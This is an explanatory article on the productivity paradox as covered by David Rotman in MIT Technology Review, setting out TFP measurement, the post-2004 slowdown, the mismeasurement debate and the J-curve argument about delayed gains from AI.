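# David Rotman on the productivity paradox: why growth stayed slow as digital technology advanced

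## What is the productivity paradox, and what did David Rotman write about it?

The productivity paradox is weak growth in measured productivity at a time of impressive new technology. Many economists call it the Solow paradox, after a remark the American economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987. The puzzle returned in the 2010s, when smartphones, social networks and machine learning were advancing quickly but productivity in most rich countries had grown slowly since about 2004.

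David Rotman, a science and business journalist, wrote about the second round of the puzzle in a series of articles for MIT Technology Review. He joined the magazine in 1998, edited it from 2005 to 2018 and then became its editor at large, according to its biography of him. He covers the economic and social effects of new technologies, and his author page lists materials science, energy and manufacturing among his interests.

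### How economists measure productivity

Labour productivity is an economy's real output (its goods and services, adjusted for price changes) per hour worked. In *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US figures, says that new technology can raise labour productivity, as can better skills, better management, larger scale and more equipment per worker.

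To better isolate technology's contribution, economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that measured increases in labour and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates the difference between labour productivity and TFP with two imaginary producers, Alice and Bob, who both complete a mile of work a day. Bob uses an excavator, and his labour productivity is five times Alice's. His lead in TFP is smaller because TFP also counts the excavator as an input.

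The method comes from Solow, who published it in 1957. He started from a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), in which output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a term A for the state of technology. Converting this to growth rates and solving for the growth of A gives the identity that statistical agencies still use:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

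Each share is the cost of that input as a fraction of the value of output. The shares add up to one, assuming that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and labour 1%, and capital's share is one-third. Capital then accounts for 1.33 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.67, which leaves 1 point for TFP. Labour productivity grows about 2%, half from TFP and half from the increase in capital per hour of work, which economists call capital deepening.

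TFP is what remains after the subtraction, so it measures technical progress only roughly. It also includes the effects of better management and economies of scale, and any error in measuring output or inputs.

Productivity matters for living standards because, as Miller and Atkinson (2013) point out in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, output per person can otherwise rise only if people work longer hours or more of them work. The Congressional Research Service (2021) adds that people can also take the gain as leisure. Higher productivity also lets employers raise wages without charging customers more. If hourly pay and output per hour both rise 2%, labour cost per unit of output stays the same. Employers need not pass the gain on to workers, however.

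### The slowdown after 2004

The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), divided the postwar American record into four periods. Labour productivity grew by an average of 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.6% from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) also put the average for 2005–2016 at 1.3%.

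A gap of 1.5 percentage points a year compounds. Ten years of growth at 2.8% raise output per hour by 32%, while ten years at 1.3% raise it by 14%. Without the slowdown, an hour of American work would have produced about 16% more at the end of the decade (1.028¹⁰ ÷ 1.013¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). Syverson conservatively estimated in 2016 that GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person.

TFP growth slowed even more sharply in proportion. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards in Canada (CSLS, 2017) calculated that it fell in the US private business sector from 1.75% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.51% in 2004–2015. The centre also reported that researchers generally agreed the trend itself broke in 2004, which would make the slowdown more than a run of bad years.

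Productivity growth also slowed outside the United States. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had compiled productivity figures for 29 other countries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that growth slowed in 28 of them. Their average growth rate fell from 2.3% to 1.1%. This is evidence against explaining the slowdown by American policy alone.

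Cette, Mojon and Fernald (2016), in *The Pre-Great Recession Slowdown in Productivity*, found that productivity growth had slowed in both the United States and Europe before the recession. The financial crisis of 2008, which hit most of these countries at once, therefore does not explain why the slowdown began. In their account, the production and use of information technology had brought the United States a burst of innovation from the late 1990s, but this ended before the crisis. In Italy and Spain, a sharp fall in real interest rates seems to have drawn resources into less productive uses, enough to lower the level of TFP.

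As a second check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues left 2008 and 2009 out of the averages, and productivity growth still slowed in 28 of the 30 countries. This may remove only part of the financial crisis's effect, because the averages still include the years after 2009 and a banking crisis can depress investment for a long time. The economist John Van Reenen, then at MIT, told Rotman for *AI is reinventing the way we invent* (2019) that the crisis might still be holding growth back. The crisis could not have started the slowdown, though it may well have prolonged it.

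### Solow's remark and the upturn of the 1990s

The original paradox arose from the slow growth of 1974–1994. In the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987 (the date given in Reed College's *Case of the Day*), Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He had devised the standard way of looking for technology in those statistics, and he won the Nobel Prize in economics that same year for his work on growth.

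Economists argued about the paradox for more than a decade. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the most common explanations. One was that computers made up only a small part of GDP and the capital stock, so they were not "everywhere" in any sense that mattered economically.

Productivity growth had already picked up by the time Triplett wrote. From the mid-1990s until 2004 it averaged 2.8% a year, slightly above its postwar pace. Optimists about AI later cited this episode as proof that a boom can follow a long disappointment, though pessimists could reply that the boom lasted about ten years.

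### From lost jobs to lost growth

Rotman came to the productivity paradox from a debate about jobs that assumed productivity was doing well. In *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs*, published in MIT Technology Review in June 2013, he asked whether computers and robots were behind the weak American job growth of the previous 10 to 15 years. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed they were, and had laid out much of the argument in their 2011 book, *Race Against the Machine*.

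Brynjolfsson's main evidence was a chart of US productivity and total employment. The two rose together for decades after the Second World War, but from 2000 productivity kept climbing while employment stalled, and by 2011 the gap was wide. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this the "great decoupling" and argued that technology caused both trends, because machines and software let firms produce more with fewer people. A second chart showed that median income had failed to rise as GDP grew, and Brynjolfsson told Rotman that "there is no economic law that says everyone will benefit."

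Rotman found several labour economists unconvinced. Richard Freeman of Harvard said it was very hard to separate the effects of technology from those of other economic forces, and doubted that technology could change enough industries quickly enough to explain the job numbers. His colleague Lawrence Katz knew of no historical case in which such changes had reduced the number of jobs over a long period, but said this time might be different. Rotman's own visits to companies were also inconclusive. Warehouses with robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon had bought, could handle up to four times as many orders as ordinary ones, but many of Kiva's customers were online retailers growing too fast to hire all the people they needed.

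David Autor, an MIT economist who studies jobs and technology, agreed that something had changed in employment around 2000, but he doubted that productivity had risen robustly in the decade since. If he was right, there was no decoupling to explain, and a sluggish economy might be enough to explain the poor job growth.

The two sides were partly talking about different quantities. Brynjolfsson was right that productivity was at "record levels", but productivity sets a record every year if it grows at all, even at 1.3%. The slowdown was in the growth rate, and a slightly flatter slope is easy to miss on a chart that covers more than sixty years. Choosing 2000 as the turning point also made the argument look stronger. Productivity kept growing fast for the next four years, and the economist Timothy Taylor objected that June on his blog, Conversable Economist, that employment in 2000 was at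 the peak of the dot-com bubble. Taylor added that the baby boomers and women who had swelled the workforce in earlier decades were no longer joining it in such numbers.

The fullest rebuttal came in September from Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours faster automation. In *Robots Are Not the Enemy*, Atkinson (2013) denied that job growth and productivity were logically related. He noted that productivity grew by about 2% a year in both Japan and the United States, yet Japan's workforce was shrinking and America's was growing because of births, retirement and immigration. He also accused Brynjolfsson and McAfee of considering only a machine's first effect, the loss of a job. He argued that the money a firm saves goes into lower prices, higher wages or profits, and people then spend it on things that other workers make.

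His most damaging point was that productivity growth should have sped up if robots were causing the jobs problem. Instead, it had slowed from 2.6% a year in 2000–2008 to 1.8% in 2008–2012, according to the figures in AIwire's *Are Robots Really a Threat to Jobs?* (2013), which reported his reply. Four years around a deep recession are weak evidence of a trend, but later data supported his point.

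The historical evidence in Miller and Atkinson's longer report is less decisive. They cited a McKinsey study of 1929 to 2009, which found that employment fell while productivity rose in only 1% of ten-year periods. That makes a lasting decoupling look improbable, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee were arguing that the old pattern had recently broken. In a public debate with Atkinson that month, McAfee blamed globalisation, outsourcing and changes in tax policy as well as technology, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *ITIF Debate* (2013).

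In his 2013 article on vanishing jobs, Rotman had described productivity growth as healthy. In April 2016, he called it "dismal for more than a decade", a period that included 2013. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), where he wrote this, was a review of *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in which the economist Robert Gordon argued that digital inventions matter less than the great inventions of a century earlier. Rotman asked whether Gordon was right, and whether slow growth would therefore last. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told him that the slowdown was real, and that the previous five years had been close to the worst for productivity growth in American records going back to the late 1800s.

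Two months later, in *Dear Silicon Valley* (2016), an essay accompanying the magazine's list of the 50 "smartest" companies, he asked why advances in AI, robotics and driverless cars were doing so little for the wider economy. "No one really knows the reason for the slowdown," he wrote, though he leaned towards the explanation that digital technology was hard to put to use in the largest industries.

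In June 2018 Rotman used the puzzle's usual name as a title. He opened *The productivity paradox* with the weakness of TFP and asked "how can the key economic measure of technological progress be so pathetic?" Brynjolfsson, who in 2013 had explained why strong productivity growth did not bring jobs, now explained why remarkable technology did not bring productivity growth. He suggested that the economy might be in a "replay of the late '80s", with the gains still to come.

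Rotman's February 2019 article, *AI is reinventing the way we invent*, shifted the focus from the use of new technology to its discovery. Economists had found that research productivity, the output of useful new ideas per unit of research effort, had been falling for decades. Rotman asked whether machine learning could reverse the decline by searching through far more possible drugs and materials than chemists could test.

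## Are the new inventions too weak, or do the statistics miss their benefits?

In his June 2018 article for MIT Technology Review, Rotman wrote that two popular explanations of the paradox "probably misconstrue what is actually going on." Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepted the productivity statistics as accurate and concluded that recent inventions matter less than earlier ones. Others, convinced that the new inventions were important, concluded that the statistics were missing their benefits.

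### Inventions that could happen only once

In *American Growth Has Slowed Down. Get Used to It* (2016), an article he adapted from his book, Gordon argued that the most important inventions came decades ago. He did not claim that people had stopped inventing things.

Gordon's *The Future of Economic Growth* (2015) describes three industrial revolutions. The first began around 1780 with steam power, cotton spinning and later the railways. The second began around 1875 and brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers. The third, the computer revolution, began in 1960. He thought the second did far more than the others because it changed so many sides of life at once. Between 1890 and 1930, the typical American city home gained electricity, gas, a telephone, running water and a sewer connection. A child born in 1870 could expect to live to 45, and one born in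 1970 to 72.

Many of these gains could not be repeated. A house gets running water once, and infant mortality that has fallen close to zero cannot fall that far again. Computers, by contrast, mostly changed entertainment, communication and information. Gordon likes domestic comparisons, such as the kitchen, which had no electric appliances in 1900 but by 1950 had nearly everything in today's except the microwave.

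His TFP figures, which Rotman quoted in his April 2016 review of the book for MIT Technology Review, show the same pattern. American TFP grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet lifted growth to 1.03% between 1994 and 2004, but it fell to 0.4% over the next ten years. Over fifty years, growth of 1.89% a year multiplies TFP by about 2.55, compared with about 1.22 at 0.4%.

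### From the record to a forecast

Gordon expected technology to keep advancing slowly and most Americans to gain even less than slow productivity growth would suggest. He predicted that the median person's disposable income would grow by 0.3% a year until 2040, or about 8% in 25 years. In 2012 he had been even gloomier, forecasting growth of 0.2% a year for the bottom 99% of earners, compared with 2% in the century before 2007.

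Much of this forecast has nothing to do with inventions. Income per person also depends on how many hours people work, and Gordon expected hours per person to fall as the baby boomers retired. The share of American adults with a job had already dropped from 64.4% in 2000 to 59.3% in January 2015. He called this demographic change a "headwind" that would slow the growth of living standards, and named three more: education, inequality and government debt. Rising inequality holds median income below the average, and paying down debt takes money from households through higher taxes or lower benefits.

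For technology itself, Gordon's basic assumption was that innovation would continue at the pace of the previous forty years. He then went through the inventions that optimists were counting on and found each of them wanting:

- A robot could not drive a delivery truck, pick out the right parcel and carry it to the door.
- 3-D printing suited one-off products, and so gave up the economies of mass production.
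- Companies used big data mainly for marketing, where one firm's gain is largely another's loss.
- A driverless car was a small improvement on a car, and truck drivers also load and unload.

Rotman accepted Gordon's account of the past but rejected this part of his forecast. Gordon's "blanket skepticism about today's technologies often sounds unjustified, even arbitrary," he wrote, and the book left out gene editing, nanotechnology and neurotechnology.

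Rotman found support in two economists who were not uncritical optimists about technology. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University had argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that apps and social media were doing little for the economy. But he told Rotman that more people were working in science than ever before, and that big advances in AI, biology or the treatment of mental illness might be 15 to 20 years away. He asked, "But how could you possibly know it won't happen?" Daron Acemoglu of MIT welcomed Gordon's book as a check on the optimists but found the technologies then close to use "amazingly rich". He granted that they might not have raised productivity yet, but thought it hard to argue that they never would. He also objected that Gordon treated innovation as "manna from heaven" and did not explain where it comes from.

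Gordon's own evidence supports their doubts about the forecast. He argued that people can foresee technology, and pointed to a 1900 *Ladies' Home Journal* article that correctly predicted cheap cars, refrigeration and wireless telephones. Yet he conceded that exhibitors at the 1939 New York World's Fair did not foresee the computer, the main invention of the following half-century, and that forecasters in 1955 could hardly have foreseen what it would become. Extrapolating TFP growth can also fail, since anyone who extended the 0.57% trend in 1994 would have missed a decade in which growth nearly doubled.

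The record also cannot establish why growth slowed. In an interview for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where Digitization Is Failing to Deliver*, Syverson offered two possible explanations for a real slowdown. Businesses may have used up the easy gains from information technology, which is close to Gordon's view. Or the opportunities may exist but be spreading too slowly from firm to firm, in which case weak inventions are not the cause.

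Gordon replied to the optimists by asking where the effects were. In his 2016 article he invited readers to play "find the robot" in shops, hotels and doctors' surgeries, and described AI as making small inroads in areas like legal searches and translation. That description has dated, but his conclusion has changed little. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expected AI to raise productivity, but not the way electricity or computers had, because it could automate too small a share of work tasks.

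Gordon has a $400 bet on this with Brynjolfsson. According to Andrew McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026), Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American nonfarm businesses grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon thought this rate would be hard to beat because the average for the 2010s was 1.1%. Later figures make it look easier. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5%.

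By July 2026 Gordon was behind in the bet. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that growth had averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019, according to Feng (2026) in *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Gordon could lose the bet and still be right about AI's contribution so far. Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total over those years. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) were more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they thought the recent pickup probably had causes that predated generative AI.

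Acemoglu has also become hard to cite against Gordon. He now expects AI to add about 0.55% to TFP over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). Spread over ten years, that would raise Gordon's 0.4% annual rate to less than 0.5%.

### What GDP leaves out

Gordon agreed that official statistics miss important benefits. He noted that GDP included little of the value of clean water and longer lives, so progress in the middle of the 20th century was even greater than the figures suggest. Supporters of the mismeasurement explanation argue that the statistics miss important benefits today as well, and in 2016 Syverson counted Brynjolfsson and McAfee among these supporters.

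Their case starts from the fact that GDP counts a product at its market price and leaves out the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. When the price is zero, the whole benefit is surplus. National accountants treat a company such as Google or Facebook as a seller of advertising to other businesses, so the searches and videos that households enjoy add nothing to household consumption. The American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017) compares such services to the unseen matter in astronomy. If someone cancels a paid subscription and uses a free service instead, GDP can fall even if that person is better off.

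The timing also fits, since smartphones and social networks spread just as measured growth weakened. People spent many hours on them that they could have spent on something else, which suggests that they valued them highly. Statistical agencies may also overlook improvements in quality, which would lead them to overstate price increases and understate growth in real output.

However, GDP's omissions can explain the slowdown only if they lowered measured growth by more after 2004 than before. Suppose true productivity growth was always half a percentage point above the official figure. Growth would then have slowed from 3.3% to 1.8% instead of from 2.8% to 1.3%, and the slowdown would still be 1.5 percentage points.

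The statistics already missed a lot before 2004. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) noted in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* that video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%. In the 1990s a government commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index missed quality improvements in new goods worth at least 0.5% a year.

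### How much would have to be missing

Syverson calculated how much additional output the statistics would have to miss to explain the slowdown. Productivity growth across the whole economy had fallen by 0.324 percentage points a quarter, and he compounded this over the 43 quarters from the end of 2004 to the third quarter of 2015. Without the slowdown, GDP would have been 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion on a base of about $18 trillion, or $8,400 for every American. Other reasonable choices of data gave between $2.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion.

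The missing output grows for as long as productivity growth stays slow. Syverson's higher figure of $3 trillion is an update for 2017, from an article for Chicago Booth, his business school. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) put the missing output at $4.2 trillion by the end of 2019.

Rotman used the $2.7 trillion figure in his June 2016 essay for MIT Technology Review. He thought the statistics might miss the value of free services, but wrote that this "doesn't account for anything close to the measured slowdown." Syverson's paper, published in final form as *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), gave him good reason to say so. It compared the missing trillions with four kinds of evidence.

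Syverson first compared countries. If the statistics were missing growth from digital services, the countries that used or produced the most digital technology should show the largest apparent slowdowns. Across 25 countries, he found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and the share of households with broadband. He found no significant relationship with the size of the technology sector either, and Ireland accounted for most of the weak link that did appear. These proxies are rough and the sample is small, but Cowen cited the result in *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) as a reason to think the slowdown is real.

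Syverson then collected other economists' estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet. Most free services need an internet connection, so what people would pay for the connection should reflect what they get from the services. Four studies of household demand for broadband gave estimates of between $17 billion and $132 billion a year, after he scaled them up to 2015. The highest is less than 5% of $2.7 trillion.

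A method based on time gives a much larger number. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow had reasoned that people spend mostly time, rather than money, on the internet, and that its benefit could be worth up to 3% of "full income", meaning income plus the value of leisure. Syverson made generous assumptions, counting 10.8 hours of leisure a day for everyone and valuing each hour at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Leisure was then worth about $86,300 a year, and adding disposable income brought full income to $128,400. Three per cent of that is about $3,850 for each person with broadband at home. After he subtracted the benefit people already had in 2004, $842 billion remained, less than a third of the missing output.

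This calculation has a weakness. The benefit per connected person comes out the same in 2004 and 2015, so all the increase comes from more people getting broadband and none from better things to do online. Even so, the benefit per person would have had to rise enormously to fill the gap.

Syverson also calculated how much the industries that supposedly produced the missing output would have had to grow. He defined them broadly, as computer and electronics manufacturing, computer services and the whole information sector, including film and broadcasting. After inflation, the value they added to the economy grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion, it would have had to grow almost fivefold, and their prices would have had to fall by about 65% instead of 15%.

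Syverson last compared GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up what everyone earns from production. The two should be equal, but since 2004 income had exceeded GDP by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year. This gap is weak evidence for mismeasurement, because it opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and the extra income was mostly profit. If companies had been paying people to make things that they then gave away, more of it should have been pay. Syverson did not consider any of his four results decisive alone, but together they leave very little of the slowdown for mismeasurement to explain.

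### Corrections that make the slowdown worse

Byrne and colleagues tried to correct the statistics. One of them was John Fernald, the Federal Reserve economist who had told Rotman that the slowdown was real. They first looked at which industries had slowed. Economists have long found output harder to measure in services such as health care than in manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade. Growth also slowed sharply in the industries where output is easier to measure. The economy's shift towards services explained almost none of the slowdown.

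They then replaced official price indexes with ones that better reflected improvements in technology. They also added intangible capital, because its uncounted value is a separate measurement problem. The table shows annual labour productivity growth in the US business sector, with each row adding a correction to the one above it.

| | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
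| Published figures | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 |
| Better prices for computers and communications equipment | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 |
| Better prices for specialised equipment and software | 3.64% | 1.63% | 2.01 |
| Broader count of intangible capital | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but more during the boom, because America made far more of its own hardware then. Computers and communications equipment made up 2.9% of the business sector's output in the late 1990s and only 0.5% by 2014, so the same error in their prices had a much smaller effect later.

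The corrections nearly cancel out for TFP because better computers count as both a larger input and a larger output. They increase the TFP slowdown only from 1.33 points to 1.37. Further adjustments for internet quality, online shopping, global trade and shale oil and gas reduce the labour productivity slowdown by about 0.2 points, but it remains slightly larger than in the published figures.

Some of these corrections rest on judgement, particularly for software, which is hard to price and makes up a growing share of investment. Byrne and colleagues therefore tried assuming, in the other side's favour, that true software prices fell 5% a year faster than the official ones, but only after 2004. This added just 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

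### Gains outside the market

Byrne and colleagues deliberately left most of the value of free services out of their corrections. They compared time online with playing football with one's children. GDP counts the ball the family buys, but not the time they spend playing, which makes the game worthwhile. Similarly, Facebook makes leisure more enjoyable without making businesses more productive.

Even if all the benefits of free digital services were counted as business output, they would account for only roughly a sixth of the productivity slowdown. Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated that these services gave American consumers an extra $25.2 billion of surplus each year, on average, from 2002 to 2011. Including all of it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

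Consumers still received those gains. Americans aged 15 and over spend only 24% of their waking time at work, and Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that if innovation now improves leisure faster than work, productivity becomes a less reliable guide to well-being. Rotman wrote in June 2016 that Facebook and Twitter "undoubtedly bring great value to many people," but that this value was not turning into much economic growth.

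## Are the gains only delayed?

In his June 2018 article for MIT Technology Review, Rotman discussed weak inventions and faulty statistics as explanations for slow productivity growth, then turned to the possibility that the gains were real but delayed. Brynjolfsson saw a possible "replay of the late '80s". He told Rotman that machine learning was already impressive, but that a company adopting it also had to rethink its business and perhaps find a new business model.

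Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for an invention that requires this much rebuilding. Many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and Brynjolfsson expected AI to become another.

### Electricity in the factory

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the way factories were built.

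In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Much of the power was lost on the way, so owners built compact factories several storeys high and placed machines according to their need for power. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little about how the work was done.

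The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor and in a lighter building, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still ran well. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design these factories. David attributed about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing TFP in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors.

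But firms do not always rebuild. European companies could buy the same computers as American ones, but Van Reenen warned Rotman that Europe had missed out on the productivity boom of the 1990s, largely because its companies were less flexible. If he was right, a country can wait decades and still not get the gains.

### The case for delay

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, which they first circulated in 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations.

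- **False hopes.** The technology may simply disappoint, as nuclear power did when it failed to become too cheap to meter. AI had its own record of this. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that a generation would be enough to substantially solve the problem of creating it. The paper granted the risk but judged it too early to dismiss the optimists.
- **Mismeasurement.** The paper cited the studies by Syverson and by Byrne and colleagues as good reason to think that this explained little of the slowdown.
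- **Concentrated gains.** A few firms may capture the benefits while others waste resources trying to take them away. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The gap between leading and average firms had also widened. But unequal gains need not be wasted, and the waste would have to be very large to cancel them out.
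- **Delay.** Firms need time to install a new technology and reorganise around it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favoured the explanation that the gains are delayed because it means the optimists and the statistics can both be right. Optimists are judging what a technology could do, while productivity figures measure what firms have already done with it. The two should differ most when an economy is being restructured.

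This makes delay an attractive explanation, but it is not yet evidence that the gains are coming. For the first ten or twenty years, the statistics are equally weak whether a technology will raise productivity later or never.

### The productivity J-curve

A year later, the same three economists turned the argument into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018). In their model, firms that adopt a general-purpose technology must also invest in intangible capital, meaning lasting assets with no physical form, such as redesigned processes, trained staff and new business models. Official statistics do not count much of this investment as output, but they do count the workers and equipment used to produce it, so firms seem to be producing less with the same inputs.

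Later, the new processes and skills help firms produce more goods that statisticians do count. Because statisticians never recorded this capital as an input, they attribute the extra output to TFP. Measured TFP growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

The paper gives the error as:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rK ÷ Y) × growth of K − (zI ÷ Y) × growth of I

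Here K is the stock of uncounted intangible capital, I is the yearly investment in it, and Y is output. The prices r (the yearly cost of using a unit of capital) and z (the cost of producing one) convert K and I into values. While a technology is new, I grows much faster than K and the error is negative. When investment levels off, K keeps growing and the error becomes positive. If both eventually grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

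Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and neither its labour nor its true efficiency changes. For three years it puts 2 units a year into reorganisation that isn't counted as output. In the fourth year it stops investing, and the stock of 6 units starts to return 10%, or 0.6 units a year.

| Year | Total output | Uncounted investment | Measured output | Change in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
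| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 98 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| 4 | 100.6 | 0 | 100.6 | +2.7% |

Most of the 2.7% rise in year four comes from the end of the investment, which frees 2 units for ordinary production. The new capital adds only 0.6 units. If that return lasts forever, it is worth 6 units today at a discount rate of 10%, exactly what the reorganisation cost. The J-curve by itself therefore only moves measured growth from earlier years to later ones. For people to end up richer, the technology must raise true efficiency, or the investment must return more than it cost.

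### How much investment the statistics missed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate intangible capital, which no one records. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may be intangible capital. In data on listed American firms from 1961 to 2017, each dollar of research and development capital was associated with about $1.85 to $3 of market value, depending on the method. They made similar estimates for software and computer hardware and used them to correct official TFP.

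In the version of the paper published in 2021, corrected TFP was 11.3% above the official level in 2004 and 15.9% above it in 2017. Software accounted for most of the difference. The method assumes that firms are competitive and that investors price them correctly. A software company's high share price may also reflect a monopoly or a bubble, which would make the correction too large.

Even at face value, these results explain little of the slowdown. A rise from 11.3% to 15.9% in 13 years means that official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year. That is a quarter of the 1.24-point fall in American TFP growth after 2004 in the Canadian estimates. But the official level was already too low in 2004, so earlier growth was understated too, and correcting that as well would make the fall larger again.

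AI could explain even less of the slowdown. Average annual GDP growth was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues translated into about $107 billion of missing output a year. Companies had spent between $26 billion and $39 billion on AI in 2016. To fill the gap, they would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment for each dollar they spent on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was possible for 2017, since earlier research had linked a dollar of computer equipment to as much as $12 of market value. But companies had spent far less on AI only a few years earlier, and by 2017 the slowdown was more than a decade old.

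### Rotman's objection

Rotman's 2018 article argues that the gains are delayed but doesn't use the name "J-curve". He used it in December 2025, in an exchange with Richard Waters of the Financial Times for *The State of AI*, a series that the newspaper ran with MIT Technology Review. By then he objected to the argument for patience because the gains from information technology, which did arrive in the mid-1990s, faded after a decade and did not return, despite smartphones and apps.

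*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of invention. Some, such as the light bulb, raise productivity growth only while they spread. Once everyone has them, output per hour stays higher but growth falls back. A general-purpose technology should raise growth for longer because it keeps prompting further inventions. Smartphones and apps were the kind of further inventions that computers should have prompted. Yet in the statistics, information technology looks more like the light bulb, which is awkward for the optimists.

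The best reply is that earlier technologies also raised productivity growth in waves. Syverson had pointed out that American labour productivity grew slowly in the early decades of electric motors and petrol engines, sped up between 1915 and 1924, slowed until 1932 and then sped up again. On this view, the end of one boom in 2004 does not rule out another. AI may also be a separate general-purpose technology, whose J-curve began only in the 2010s or with the chatbots of the 2020s.

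The historical parallel is loose. Electricity's lull lasted about eight years, while productivity growth stayed weak for some fifteen years after 2004, and the second upturn in the electricity era coincided with the recovery from the Great Depression. It is more convincing to give AI its own curve of delayed gains, but that cannot explain a slowdown that began in 2005, because few companies used AI before 2015. The argument then becomes a forecast that AI will raise productivity growth later.

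The forecast is also hard to disprove. Scott Stern, an MIT economist, told Rotman in 2018 that general-purpose technologies "take a lifetime to reorganize around" and suggested checking for the effects in 2050. Almost any productivity figure published before then fits the forecast.

The J-curve model can be tested sooner, because it ties the upturn to investment rather than to a date. If companies stop increasing their spending on reorganisation around AI and measured TFP growth is still weak several years later, the model will have failed for AI. Another test is whether early adopters' productivity dips and recovers before that of similar firms that waited. If it never recovers, the early adopters were probably not building anything valuable. A lasting fall in share prices would be weaker evidence, since investors can overvalue or undervalue companies.

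### The figures through 2026

Solow made his remark about eight years before productivity growth picked up. If 2018 was like the late 1980s, the next boom would come around 2026.

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is well above the 1.3% of 2005–2015 but below the 2.8% of the last boom. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing. Single quarters are a poor guide, since the rate had been 5.2% a year earlier and fell to 1.8% in the following quarter.

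Brynjolfsson thinks the payoff has begun. In February 2026 he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and wrote that the United States was moving from an "investment phase into a harvest phase". Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he drew on revised employment figures, which showed that employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 instead of the 584,000 first reported. The economy had kept growing at a healthy pace, and more output from almost the same number of workers implies higher productivity. Brynjolfsson added that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

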